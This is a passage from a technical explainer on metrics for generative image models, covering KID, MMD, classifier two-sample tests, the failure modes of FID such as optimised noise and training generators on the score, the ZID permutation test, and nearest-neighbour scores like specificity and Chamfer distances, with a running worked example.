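where d is the number of features, 2,048. Multiplying out the cube produces products of up to three features, so KID compares skewness, or lopsidedness, as well as means and covariances. The kernel has no settings to tune.

KID also has a simple unbiased estimate, i.e. one that equals the true value on average over many repeated samples. For m generated and n real images it is

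Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m−1) + Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n−1) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn.

The condition i ≠ j excludes comparisons of an image with itself, which would make each set look too similar to itself and push the estimate up. Without them, a correctly computed KID can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero, as *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) warns users of its microscopy benchmark.

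Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimate of FID exists. When they compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which come from the same source, KID was practically zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. In their protocol, the evaluator draws 1,000 images from each set, computes KID, repeats this 100 times, and reports the mean and standard deviation. Using small subsets saves time because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of images.

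An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to detect a real difference. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) simulated pairs of datasets with 100 features and 100 examples per set, making one set 5% to 25% less spread out than the other. A test based on KID detected the difference less than a quarter of the time.

KID's kernel also misses some differences between distributions. If two distributions have the same moments up to third order (means, covariances and the corresponding averages of triple products), their true KID is zero, however much they differ otherwise. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which compares tests for generators in the precision sciences, therefore classifies MMD with a polynomial kernel as a pseudo-metric rather than a true distance.

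A Gaussian kernel removes this blind spot:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ).

The similarity is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The Gaussian kernel does not assume that the data are Gaussian. *M3-Score* (2026), an evaluation method for generated radiology images, notes that the true MMD with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

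Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, combine this kernel with CLIP features and call the result CMMD. They fix σ at 10, use the unbiased estimate of MMD² and multiply it by 1,000 so that the values are easier to read. For text-to-image models, they compare equal numbers of real and generated images with the same captions.

They also showed that the Fréchet distance can miss differences between distributions because it assumes they are Gaussian. They compared a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a mixture of four clouds, which they moved further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0 throughout, while the MMD distance rose from 0 to 244.9.

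The table applies both kernels to the worked example. Each set counts as a complete distribution, so the averages include comparisons of a number with itself. The bandwidth of 5 is arbitrary, but it suits ranges 8 units wide.

| Set | MMD² to Train, cubic kernel | MMD² to Train, Gaussian kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out | 121,000 | 0.011 |
| Fresh | 113,000 | 0.011 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 408,000,000 | 0.41 |
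| Off-target | 0.3 | 0.77 |

The cubic values are huge because they involve cubes of raw numbers as large as 38. The cubic kernel misjudges Off-target in the same way as the Fréchet distance. Train and Off-target are both symmetric around 19, so comparing their skewness reveals no difference either. The Gaussian kernel correctly puts Off-target last and gives Fresh the same score as real held-out data, but it still gives Copier a perfect score.

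MMD depends on the kernel bandwidth σ. With a very small σ, only exact matches count as similar, and Fresh and Half both score 0.33. With a very large σ, MMD depends almost entirely on the means, which are the same for Fresh and Off-target. Jayasumana and colleagues found that the bandwidth had little effect on CMMD's overall trends, but anyone who uses a Gaussian kernel with another encoder should recheck this.

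### Letting a classifier find the difference

Each of these distances uses a formula that fixes in advance which differences count. The classifier two-sample test, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) developed for modern classifiers, instead learns from the data which differences count. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of real and generated examples, labels them 1 and 0 respectively, and trains a classifier on one part of the mixture. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier does no better than guessing, which is the ideal result for the generator.

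Accuracy can differ from 50% by chance. If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy on n test examples has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples. An accuracy of 55% on 1,000 examples is therefore more than three standard deviations above guessing, which is strong evidence that the distributions differ.

Some evaluators report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random real example a higher score than a random generated one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates real from generated examples perfectly. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) uses AUC alongside accuracy to check simulated astronomical data.

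The test has a precise meaning for an ideal classifier. As *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) explains, the best possible classifier gives an example x the score

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)),

and its training loss then depends only on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The loss (the average over real examples plus the average over generated ones) is log 4 minus twice the divergence. It is log 4 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap at all.

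Six numbers are too few to train a classifier, but we can work out the best possible accuracy from how each model behaves. Suppose the model behind Half spreads its samples evenly between 0 and 8. The best rule is to call every number in that range generated and every number above it real. This rule classifies all the generated numbers and half of the real ones correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. For Off-target, a classifier that learns the two real ranges gets every value right, so its accuracy is 100%.

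A real classifier may perform much worse than the ideal one. An accuracy of 50% may only mean that the network was too small, or had too few examples, to find a difference that exists. An accuracy of 100% can be just as hard to interpret, because traces of file compression may be enough to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier perfectly separates both of two models' samples from real data, its accuracy can't show which model is better.

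## Why a low Fréchet distance can mislead

In the worked example, Off-target has a Fréchet distance of zero to Train, although none of its values could occur in the real data. A low FID can also mislead about image models, for four reasons. The formula compares only means and covariances. On ImageNet, the best models already get a lower FID than real photographs do. Developers can train a model to lower its FID directly. FID is also a single number, so it does not show what kind of error remains.

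### Noise that scores better than photographs

In *What FID Hides*, Chen started from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and optimised the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID against the photographs was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a second set of 512 real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the optimised noise scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0. KID was practically zero for both noise and photographs, so it did not distinguish them.

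Part of this gap comes from the test's design. With 512 images and 2,048 features, most of the 58.6 is sampling error, and the noise avoided that error because Chen fitted it to the same photographs used for scoring. Another of Chen's tests removes this advantage by using artificial features that form two clusters but have the same true mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 2,000 examples per set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and real ones 24.3. Increasing the sets to 25,000 examples did not separate them, as the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

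Chen proves that for any real distribution with some spread, there is a different distribution at Fréchet distance zero. If the real features are not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one example. If they are Gaussian, the bell curve along each independent direction can be replaced with two equally likely values, one standard deviation below the mean and one above it. This preserves the mean and variance but leaves only two possible values along each direction.

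With small samples, FID can even favour a model with slightly too little variety. Chen pulled the features of 2,500 real images 10% closer to their mean, and the average FID fell from 19.50 to 19.43. In a test with 200 examples per set, FID correctly rated a severe loss of variety as worse than a mild one in only 27 of 100 comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50. A plausible reason is that shrinking the features also shrinks their sampling errors.

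### Testing whether a difference is larger than chance

Chen's proposed replacement, ZID, relies on a permutation test, which shows how large a score can arise by chance. The evaluator pools the real and generated examples, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated", and recomputes the score, many times over. If both sets come from the same distribution, the true labels are no different from any other shuffle, so their score should rarely be among the highest. The p-value is

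p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/500, or 0.002.

Half and Train are small enough that we can try every shuffle. Their means differ by 15.3. There are 924 ways to divide the twelve numbers into two sets of six, and 76 of them give a difference at least this large in either direction, so p = 76/924 ≈ 0.08. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this test can't establish that Half differs from Train with only six numbers per set.

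ZID uses a more elaborate score than a difference of means:

1. Measure the similarity of every pair of pooled examples in three ways. One uses ranks in a graph that links similar examples, and the other two use a Gaussian kernel with a wide and a narrow bandwidth.
2. For each way, add up the similarities among the m real examples (U_real) and among the n generated ones (U_gen).
3. Compute W = U_real/(m−1) + U_gen/(n−1) and D = U_real − U_gen. W is high when both sets are more alike internally than a random split would be, for example because one has shifted. D is low when the generated examples lie closer together than the real ones.
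4. Standardise these six numbers (a W and a D for each way) by their means and standard deviations under shuffling.
5. Convert each into a tail probability r, the chance that a standard normal variable is at least as far from zero. Sort these from smallest to largest, and let q be the smallest of 6r₁/1, 6r₂/2, …, 6r₆/6, or 1 if that is smaller. The score is −log q.

One very unusual number is enough to produce a high score. The noise images scored 17.2 and the real photographs 0.86. None of 499 shuffles reached the noise images' score, while the photographs had an unremarkable p-value of 0.328. Chen notes that the noise images have no valid p-value, because the optimiser had fitted them to the reference set.

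Chen also tested ZID on eight kinds of artificial change to CIFAR-10 features, with 200 examples per set. ZID detected every kind in at least 70% of runs. Each of twelve other methods had a detection rate of 8% or lower on at least one kind. FID was still better at some tasks. For example, when two of the ten classes were missing, FID detected the loss in 93% of runs and ZID in 85%.

The p-value is of little use for ranking models. All seven comparisons of real images with samples from BigGAN and a CIFAR-10 diffusion model gave the minimum p-value, 0.002, and any imperfect model will fail such a test if the sample is large enough. The ZID score can rank models, but only when every comparison uses the same sample size, encoder and reference set.

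### Scores below those of real photographs

Yang and colleagues recomputed the scores of existing ImageNet models. Several models scored between 1.0 and 1.6, below the 1.68 of real validation images, although people can still tell the models' images from photographs.

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored random selections of ImageNet's training images, instead of a model's output, against the full training set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. A program that stored 50,000 training images, about 4% of the set, and returned them unchanged would therefore beat every existing model in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

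Vashist and colleagues conclude that a low FID requires only a matching mean and covariance, which a small subset already has. The scores also follow almost exactly the K/N pattern of sampling error that Chong and Forsyth described, with a true distance of zero. Multiplying each score by its number of images gives nearly the same result each time, about 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500. Practically all of the 4.13 is therefore sampling error.

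A perfect model would therefore score roughly 0.85 with 50,000 samples, and a lower score is not evidence of a better model. The validation images score 1.68, about twice as much, which suggests that they differ slightly from the training images, perhaps in how people collected or processed them. The two groups computed their scores separately, so differences in software may also contribute. If the images do differ, it is less surprising that models score below 1.68, because a model can learn peculiarities of the training set that the validation images lack.

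Small differences near the bottom of the scale say little about which model is better. Vashist and colleagues scored 100,000 samples from each of these models:

| Model | FID | DINOv2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 80 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 |

DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL have similar FIDs, but their DINOv2 distances differ by a factor of almost three. FID and DINOv2 distance rank Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2 in opposite orders.

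### Training a model on the score

For years, researchers mostly used FID to evaluate finished models. Yang and colleagues turned it into a training objective, which they call FD-loss. The formula is differentiable, so software can work out how to adjust a generator to lower its score. The obstacle is that a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, while a training step can handle only about 1,000. FD-loss gets around this by estimating the distance from many past images and computing the adjustments from the newest ones only:

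1. A pretrained generator produces 1,024 images, and a frozen encoder computes their features.
2. The program updates running averages of the features and of their pairwise products. Each new average is 0.999 times the old one plus 0.001 times the average of the new images.
3. It derives the mean and covariance from these averages and computes the Fréchet distance to the stored mean and covariance of the training set.
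4. It adjusts the generator to reduce this distance, treating the old averages as constants.

The generator receives no real images in this phase. pMF-B is a small model that produces an image in one step. With Inception-v3 as the encoder, its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81. Without the running averages, its FID rose to 3.84, because 1,024 images give too noisy an estimate.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the training with other encoders. Raw Fréchet distances are not comparable between encoders, so they divide each one by the distance of real validation images:

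ratio = distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training).

A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as real validation images are. FDr6 is the average ratio over six encoders: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, CLIP, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, on images and captions).

| Encoder used for training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
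| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

The CLIP ratio is the fairest check because none of these models was trained on CLIP features. Training on SigLIP2 alone more than halved the CLIP ratio but more than doubled FID. Of the five trained models, the one with the lowest FID has the worst CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues also judged its objects less well formed than those of the models trained with newer encoders.

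Training on Inception-v3 still improved every ratio in the table a little. But it harmed JiT-B, a model that normally needs 200 network evaluations per image, raising FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48 even though FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76. The training also cut the model to a single evaluation, which may explain the loss of quality. Vashist and colleagues found the same with the larger JiT-H, whose FID fell from 1.65 to 0.39 while its DINOv2 distance rose from 80 to 124.

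In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times the normal learning rate. The resulting model had a FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, while real validation images have an Inception Score of 232. Its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and its FDr6 was 50.66.

FDr6 is harder to exploit than FID, but it still compares only means and covariances. It is also a plain average, so the encoders with the largest ratios dominate it. SigLIP2 and CLIP account for two thirds of the original pMF-B's 13.70. Developers can also train on some of its encoders. The best model in the study, a larger pMF trained on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE, has an FDr6 of 1.89. Its ratios for three of the six encoders are below 1, which lowers the average, but its CLIP ratio is still 5.77.

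Yang and colleagues therefore also ran a human study, in which 17 participants cast 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, a participant saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Participants preferred images from the models trained with FD-loss to those from the original versions, but they preferred real photographs to images from even the best model, whose FID of 0.77 is less than half that of real validation images. The study measured fidelity but not coverage. All the trained models in it had used the three-encoder combination, so the claim that training on Inception-v3 alone gives worse-looking images rests on the researchers' own inspection and on measurements with the other encoders.

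In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this problem Fréchet hacking. The targeted distance keeps falling while the images, or their distances under other encoders, stop improving or get worse. To demonstrate this, they left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the pattern is plainly visible. Hacking also appeared in ordinary FD-loss training, where JiT-B's Inception ratio improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

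Their remedy adds an encoder that keeps learning. The generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance while the new encoder learns features that increase it, which exposes differences that the frozen encoders miss. Multiplying all the features by a constant would also increase the distance, so the method rescales them to give the real features a fixed spread. For JiT-L, the average ratio over three encoders not used as fixed training targets fell from 5.46 with FD-loss to 3.20 with this method. These ratios are also based on Fréchet distances, so they can't detect errors that leave the features' means and covariances unchanged.

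### One number without a direction

Swapping the real and generated sets does not change the Fréchet distance. Suppose the real features have a standard deviation of 10 along some direction. A model with a standard deviation of 8 and one with 12 both add (8 − 10)² = (12 − 10)² = 4 to the distance, although the first produces too little variety and the second too much.

Chen observed this ambiguity in DiT-XL/2 at guidance values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. FID was lowest at 2 and rose on both sides. ZID's signed D values showed too much spread at 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8 in all six ImageNet classes tested, so even the setting with the best FID had lost some variety.

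*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* divides the distance into contributions from individual directions in feature space. The Fréchet distance is the least average squared movement that turns one fitted Gaussian into the other. If this movement takes a real feature vector x to T(x), the contribution of a direction w, a vector of length 1, is

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²,

the average squared movement along w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total distance.

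The paper applies this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with photographs from COCO as the reference. At 50 denoising steps, FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. To interpret this direction, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to find the photographs that best matched each description, then computed the difference between the two sets' average Inception features. A combination of these differences approximated the direction fairly well (a cosine of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). Simplicity of composition had by far the largest weight in this combination, and the generated pictures were simpler than the photographs.

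This helps explain what the paper calls sign reversal, where a change that improves individual images raises the Fréchet distance. Lee and Pak found that adding denoising steps has this effect on COCO when ImageReward is used to measure image quality. Two thirds of the rise in FID between 15 and 50 steps came from the main direction, as the generated images moved further towards simple compositions. Labelling this direction "simplicity" is only approximate, since the simplicity direction alone accounts for about two fifths of the rise.

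The researchers repeated the analysis with the six collections that Lee and Pak had used as references, and found a similar drift each time. The generated images moved away from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, whose FIDs rose, and towards the two collections of faces, whose FIDs fell. The main cause of the higher FID on COCO was therefore a shift in average content, not a loss of variety. The higher FID correctly reflected that the images had become less like COCO as a collection. ImageReward can't detect such a shift because it rates each image separately. The two metrics contradict each other only if one treats FID as a measure of average image quality.

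The same method can correct explanations of high distances in other fields. Protein FID compares generated protein structures with known ones. For the generator La-Proteina, a direction associated with overly regular structures contributed 66% of the distance. Earlier researchers had partly blamed high Protein FID values on missing beta sheets, a common structural element. The direction that separates beta sheets from alpha helices contributed only 5.5%, although 58% of the generated proteins had no beta sheet.

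### Where FID still ranks models correctly

FID still detects large gaps in coverage well. Vashist and colleagues scored sets of 50,000 real images drawn from fewer and fewer ImageNet classes. FID rose from 0.76 with all 1,000 classes to 7.80 with 500, 17.66 with 250 and 35.46 with 100. It also rose to 7.72 when all the classes were present but a tenth of them supplied half the images. It was much less sensitive to repetition. A set of 10,000 different images, each included five times, scored only 3.47.

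FID also tends to order versions of the same model sensibly. For four sizes of iMF, from smallest to largest, Vashist and colleagues measured FIDs of 3.17, 2.09, 1.58 and 1.48, and the DINOv2 distance gave the same order. Both distances also fell as DiT-XL/2 went from 50 to 125 to 250 steps, and as IMM went from one to two, four and eight. In Chen's tests, FID rose steadily as StyleGAN2's faces became less varied and more typical-looking.

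Even a large gap in FID can mislead when comparing different kinds of model. RAR-XL, which generates an image piece by piece, has a better FID than DiT-XL/2 with 50 steps, 1.19 against 3.36, but a much worse DINOv2 distance, 263 against 169. BigGAN has a better FID than one-step IMM, 6.67 against 8.11, but its DINOv2 distance is almost twice as large and its images look less varied. The DINOv2 distance is closer to human judgement than FID, but it isn't definitive either.

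FID can also mislead when the model is kept fixed. Using more sampling steps lowered FID for DiT-XL/2, which was trained on ImageNet, but raised it for Stable Diffusion 1.5 when ImageNet was the reference. Stable Diffusion was trained on a much broader collection of web images, so its samples can improve without looking more like ImageNet. FID is therefore most reliable for comparing versions of one model that was trained on the reference dataset without using Inception features.

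## Specificity and generalisation as mean nearest-neighbour distances

Specificity and the generalisation distance separately measure two errors that a Fréchet distance combines: unrealistic samples and missing parts of the real data. Specificity is the mean distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example, and the generalisation distance is the mean distance from each real example to its nearest generated sample. Both are older than FID, and neither requires a Gaussian or a kernel.

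### From shapes to images

A statistical shape model describes each shape, such as the outline of a hand, by the positions of a fixed number of points. It learns the average shape and the main ways in which shapes differ from it, and it generates new shapes by varying these. The points have to correspond, so that the same point marks the tip of the thumb on every hand. *3D Statistical Shape Models Using Direct Optimisation of Description Length* (Davies, Twining and colleagues, 2002) shows the effect of poor correspondence with two models built from the same 17 hand outlines. The first used manually marked natural landmarks, such as fingertips. The second matched only one landmark and spaced the other points evenly along the outline. The first model generated plausible hands, but the second also generated impossible ones.

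The researchers wanted software to find corresponding points automatically, so they had to define what makes one model better than another, and they named three properties. A model has generalisation ability if it can describe any instance of the object, including unseen ones. It is specific if it can represent only valid instances, and compact if it needs few parameters. They measured generalisation ability by the leave-one-out reconstruction error described in the first section. Shape modellers still measure it by reconstruction error on unseen shapes, as Iyer, Karanam and Elhabian (2025) do in *Mesh2SSM++*.

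Computing a reconstruction error requires a model that can encode a given example, which many image generators can't do. The Manchester group of Davies and colleagues used only distances between samples when it extended specificity and generalisation to images. Schestowitz (2007), in *Appearance Model Evaluation*, describes each image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel intensities. The training images form one cloud of points and the generated images form another, and the two clouds coincide for an ideal model.

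### Computing the two scores

Let x₁, …, x_N be the real examples and y₁, …, y_M the generated ones. Then

specificity = (1/M) Σⱼ minᵢ |yⱼ − xᵢ|^λ

generalisation distance = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|^λ

The exponent λ can be any positive number. With λ = 1, the scores are plain average distances. A larger exponent gives more weight to samples far from any real example. In the worked example, Off-target's specificity is about 7 times Fresh's with λ = 1 and 50 times with λ = 2.

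Twining and colleagues compute specificity as follows:

1. Draw a large generated set from the model. For models of 36 brain scans, they drew 500,000 samples.
2. Find the training example nearest to each sample, and raise the distance to the power λ.
3. Average the M results.
4. Divide their standard deviation by √(M − 1) to get the standard error.

For the generalisation distance, the evaluator swaps the two sets and averages over the N real examples, so the standard error has √(N − 1) in the denominator. Generating more samples reduces the standard error of specificity as far as computing time allows, but N is fixed. Specificity is therefore the more reliable score when the training set is small.

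For example, Half has a specificity of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.22, and a generalisation distance of 13.5 with a standard error of 5.9. If the model behind Half produced 600 numbers instead of six, the standard error of specificity would fall to about 0.02, but that of generalisation would still be about 5.9. The standard error of specificity is calculated with the training set fixed, so it leaves out how much the score would change with different training examples.

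### Copying gets a perfect score

These are the scores against Train, with λ = 1:

| Set | Specificity | Generalisation distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Fresh | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1.00 | 13.5 |
| Off-target | 9.86 | 10.06 |

Off-target, which had a perfect Fréchet distance, does badly on both scores. Half has good specificity because all its values are realistic, but a poor generalisation distance because it never reaches the upper range. Its small lead over Fresh in specificity is due to chance, since the models behind both would score 1.00 with unlimited samples.

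The main weakness of these scores is that Copier gets zero on both. The generalisation distance would reveal a model that repeats a single training example, but Copier returns all of them, so reporting both scores doesn't reveal its copying.

Less extreme overfitting causes the same problem in practice. Iyer and colleagues warn that shape models prone to overfitting often reconstruct their training shapes well and score well on properties such as specificity, but have larger errors on test shapes. They recommend reading those results alongside the test errors.

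With Held-out as the reference, Fresh and Copier each score 1.33 in both directions, so a test for copying has to compare distances to the training set with distances to Held-out.

### Why specificity estimates cross-entropy

The cross-entropy of a model relative to the real distribution is the average of −log p(z) over the model's samples z, where p is the density of the real data. It is low when the samples fall where real data are common. Nobody knows p for real images, but the distance to the nearest training example contains information about it. The argument runs roughly like this:

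1. Draw a small ball of radius r around a generated sample z. If there are N training examples, the expected number inside the ball is about N p(z) c rᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions and c is the volume of a ball of radius 1.
2. The nearest training example lies roughly where this number reaches 1, so rᵈ ≈ 1 / (N c p(z)). Short distances therefore indicate high density.
3. Taking logarithms gives d log r ≈ −log p(z) − log(Nc).
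4. Averaging over all samples turns −log p(z) into the cross-entropy. The term log(Nc) is the same for every model scored against the same training set.
5. Specificity averages r^λ instead of log r. By step 2, r^λ is proportional to exp((λ/d) × (−log p(z))). If λ/d is small, exp(a) is close to 1 + a, so specificity rises almost in a straight line with the cross-entropy.

*Specificity as a graph-based estimator of cross-entropy and KL divergence* (2006) derives the relation between specificity and these two quantities for large numbers of examples, including the constants. The relation also held for fairly small training sets in its experiments with artificial data. *Specificity* (Twining and Taylor, 2011) treats the score as an estimator of the divergence between the real distribution and the model. This work gave a theoretical basis to a score that researchers had justified only by intuition.

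Cross-entropy is the sum of the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its samples are, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution. Specificity can therefore improve because the model has moved closer to the real distribution or because its samples have become less spread out. The generalisation distance instead approximates the average of −log q(x) over real examples x, where q is the model's density. With held-out examples, this average is the negative log-likelihood from the first section.

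The argument fails for Copier at step 1, which assumes that the training examples are scattered at random around z. Copier places z exactly on one of them, so r is zero whatever the density.

### Scoring the cross-entropies directly

Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, keep the logarithm instead of averaging powers. They start from a known estimator of the cross-entropy of a set X relative to a set Y, which is the average over X of

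log( N_Y e^(−Ψ(k)) c Dᵈ ).

Here D is the distance from an example in X to its kth nearest neighbour in Y, and N_Y is the number of examples in Y. The factor e^(−Ψ(k)), where Ψ is the digamma function, corrects the average for the randomness of nearest-neighbour distances. This factor is about 1.78 for k = 1. To estimate the entropy of X itself, the same formula uses distances within X and replaces N_Y with N_X − 1.

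From these estimators they build three scores. Precision cross-entropy measures fidelity. Recall cross-entropy detects dropped modes, and recall entropy detects what they call mode shrinkage, where a model reaches a mode but produces nearly identical samples there. They separate the last two because earlier scores combined both losses in one number. For the worked example, with k = 1 and Train as the real data, the estimators give:

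| Set | Cross-entropy, generated to real | Cross-entropy, real to generated | Entropy within the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.34 |
| Fresh | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.34 |
| Copier | −∞ | −∞ | 4.27 |
| Half | 2.92 | 4.35 | 2.88 |
| Off-target | 5.34 | 5.35 | −∞ |

Lower is better in the first two columns. In the third, a value far below that of real data means the samples are too alike. Half has lost variety by this measure, and Off-target's entropy is minus infinity because it repeats the number 19. The true value for the model behind Fresh is log 16, or 2.77, in all three columns, so the estimates from six numbers are rough. Copier gets the best possible value in both directions, as it did with plain distances.

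### When one training example is nearest to half the samples

A single training example can dominate specificity if it is the nearest neighbour of many generated images. Such an example is usually called a hub. Twining and colleagues built models from 36 three-dimensional brain scans aligned by four different algorithms, and generated 1,000 images from each model. The same training scan was the nearest neighbour of 502, 505, 496 and 274 of the 1,000 images from the four models. About 40% of the training scans were nearest to few or no generated images.

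The models looked reasonable, so the researchers traced the problem to how they represent images. These models generate an image by warping a reference picture, and resampling the pixels loses some detail. All generated images therefore lie on a surface in the space of possible images, while the training scans lie slightly off it. The distance from a generated image to a scan combines the scan's distance from the surface with the distance along it. A scan unusually close to the surface can therefore be the nearest neighbour of generated images that have more in common with other scans.

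Moving each training scan to the closest point on the surface removed most of the effect. The most popular scan was then the nearest neighbour of 82 to 125 of the 1,000 images, depending on the algorithm. But the surface may be curved, in which case straight-line distances between points on it are too short. Twining and colleagues therefore compared only the brightness patterns of the aligned scans, which they could do because they wanted to evaluate the alignment and not the whole model. The scans and the generated patterns then lie in the same flat, 35-dimensional space, so no gap remains.

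Hubs are easy to check for with any encoder. Computing specificity already finds each sample's nearest reference example, so the evaluator only needs to count how often each reference example appears. If a few examples are the nearest neighbours of most samples, specificity mainly measures the distance to those few.

An early draft of the Manchester work, *Specificity and Generalisation*, raises the related concern that both scores ignore most of the distances between images. Averaging over the k nearest neighbours would use more of these distances. In *Generalisation*, Schestowitz (2010) mentions this option but warns that k must be chosen carefully.

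### Chamfer scores: the same distances in feature space

Vashist and colleagues include this average in their 2026 scores, Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage. With an encoder f,

Chamfer-Fidelity = average over generated y of (1/K) Σₖ ‖f(y) − f(xₖ)‖,

where x₁, …, x_K are now the K real images nearest to y in feature space. Chamfer-Coverage swaps the real and generated images. With K = 1, the two scores are specificity and the generalisation distance with λ = 1, computed on features instead of pixels. The name comes from the Chamfer distance, which researchers in 3D vision use to compare two clouds of points. It adds up the average nearest-neighbour distances in both directions, whereas Vashist and colleagues report them separately.

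Increasing K changes the scores gradually. For 10,000 images from the one-step generator iMF-XL/2, Chamfer-Fidelity with Inception features rose from 10.50 at K = 1 to 11.04 at K = 3 and 15.12 at K = 100.

The two scores separated the errors well in the previous section's tests on real ImageNet images. As the number of classes fell from 1,000 to 100, Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 12.99, while Chamfer-Fidelity stayed at about 11.2. Wrong proportions had much less effect on Chamfer-Coverage. When a tenth of the classes supplied half the images, it rose only to 10.26, although FID rose tenfold. A few samples near each real image are enough to keep the distances short, so a model can produce some kinds of image far too rarely and still get a good score.

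Chamfer-Coverage also depends on how many images the model generates. When real images were used in place of generated ones, Chamfer-Coverage fell from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000, while Chamfer-Fidelity barely changed. In step 2 of the cross-entropy argument, distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), and this fall would fit a d of about 16. At that rate, halving the distance would take about 65,000 times as many images. Models therefore need to be compared using equal numbers of generated images for Chamfer-Coverage and equal numbers of reference images for Chamfer-Fidelity.

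Neither score has a natural scale. If the worked example were in centimetres, converting it to millimetres would multiply every score by ten. In feature space, the encoder and the type of distance set the scale. The same comparison of real images with real images gives these values of Chamfer-Fidelity:

| Encoder | Distance | Chamfer-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | Euclidean | 10.65 |
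| Inception-v3 | sum of absolute differences | 315.10 |
| Inception-v3 | cosine | 0.62 |
| DINOv2, largest version | Euclidean | 31.83 |
| DINOv2, smallest version | Euclidean | 40.50 |

Such choices can also change which model scores better. With DINOv2 features rescaled to length 1, one-step IMM has better Chamfer-Fidelity than BigGAN (80.50 against 81.82, after multiplying by 100; lower is better). Without the rescaling, BigGAN is slightly better (43.30 against 43.40).

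Processing that makes all images more alike also shortens nearest-neighbour distances. While checking specificity against anatomical labels, Twining and colleagues found that deliberately misaligning brain images by less than about 0.4 pixels improved specificity, because resampling blurred the images and moved them towards the average.

The score of unused real images again provides a scale, but it isn't a target to beat. iMF-XL/2 scores 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 that Vashist and colleagues measured for real photographs with the same encoder and numbers of images. A model can score better than real photographs by producing mostly typical images, which lie close to many others.

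Both measures can still miss copying. Vashist and colleagues draw their reference images at random from the training set, so a model that returned exactly those images would score 0 on both measures. A model that copied at random from the whole training set would score about the same as their control, since the control also consists of training images.

### Related scores for 3D shapes

Researchers who generate 3D objects such as chairs and cars use three similar scores to compare a set of generated shapes with a set of real ones. The scores depend on a distance between two shapes, often the Chamfer distance between points on their surfaces.

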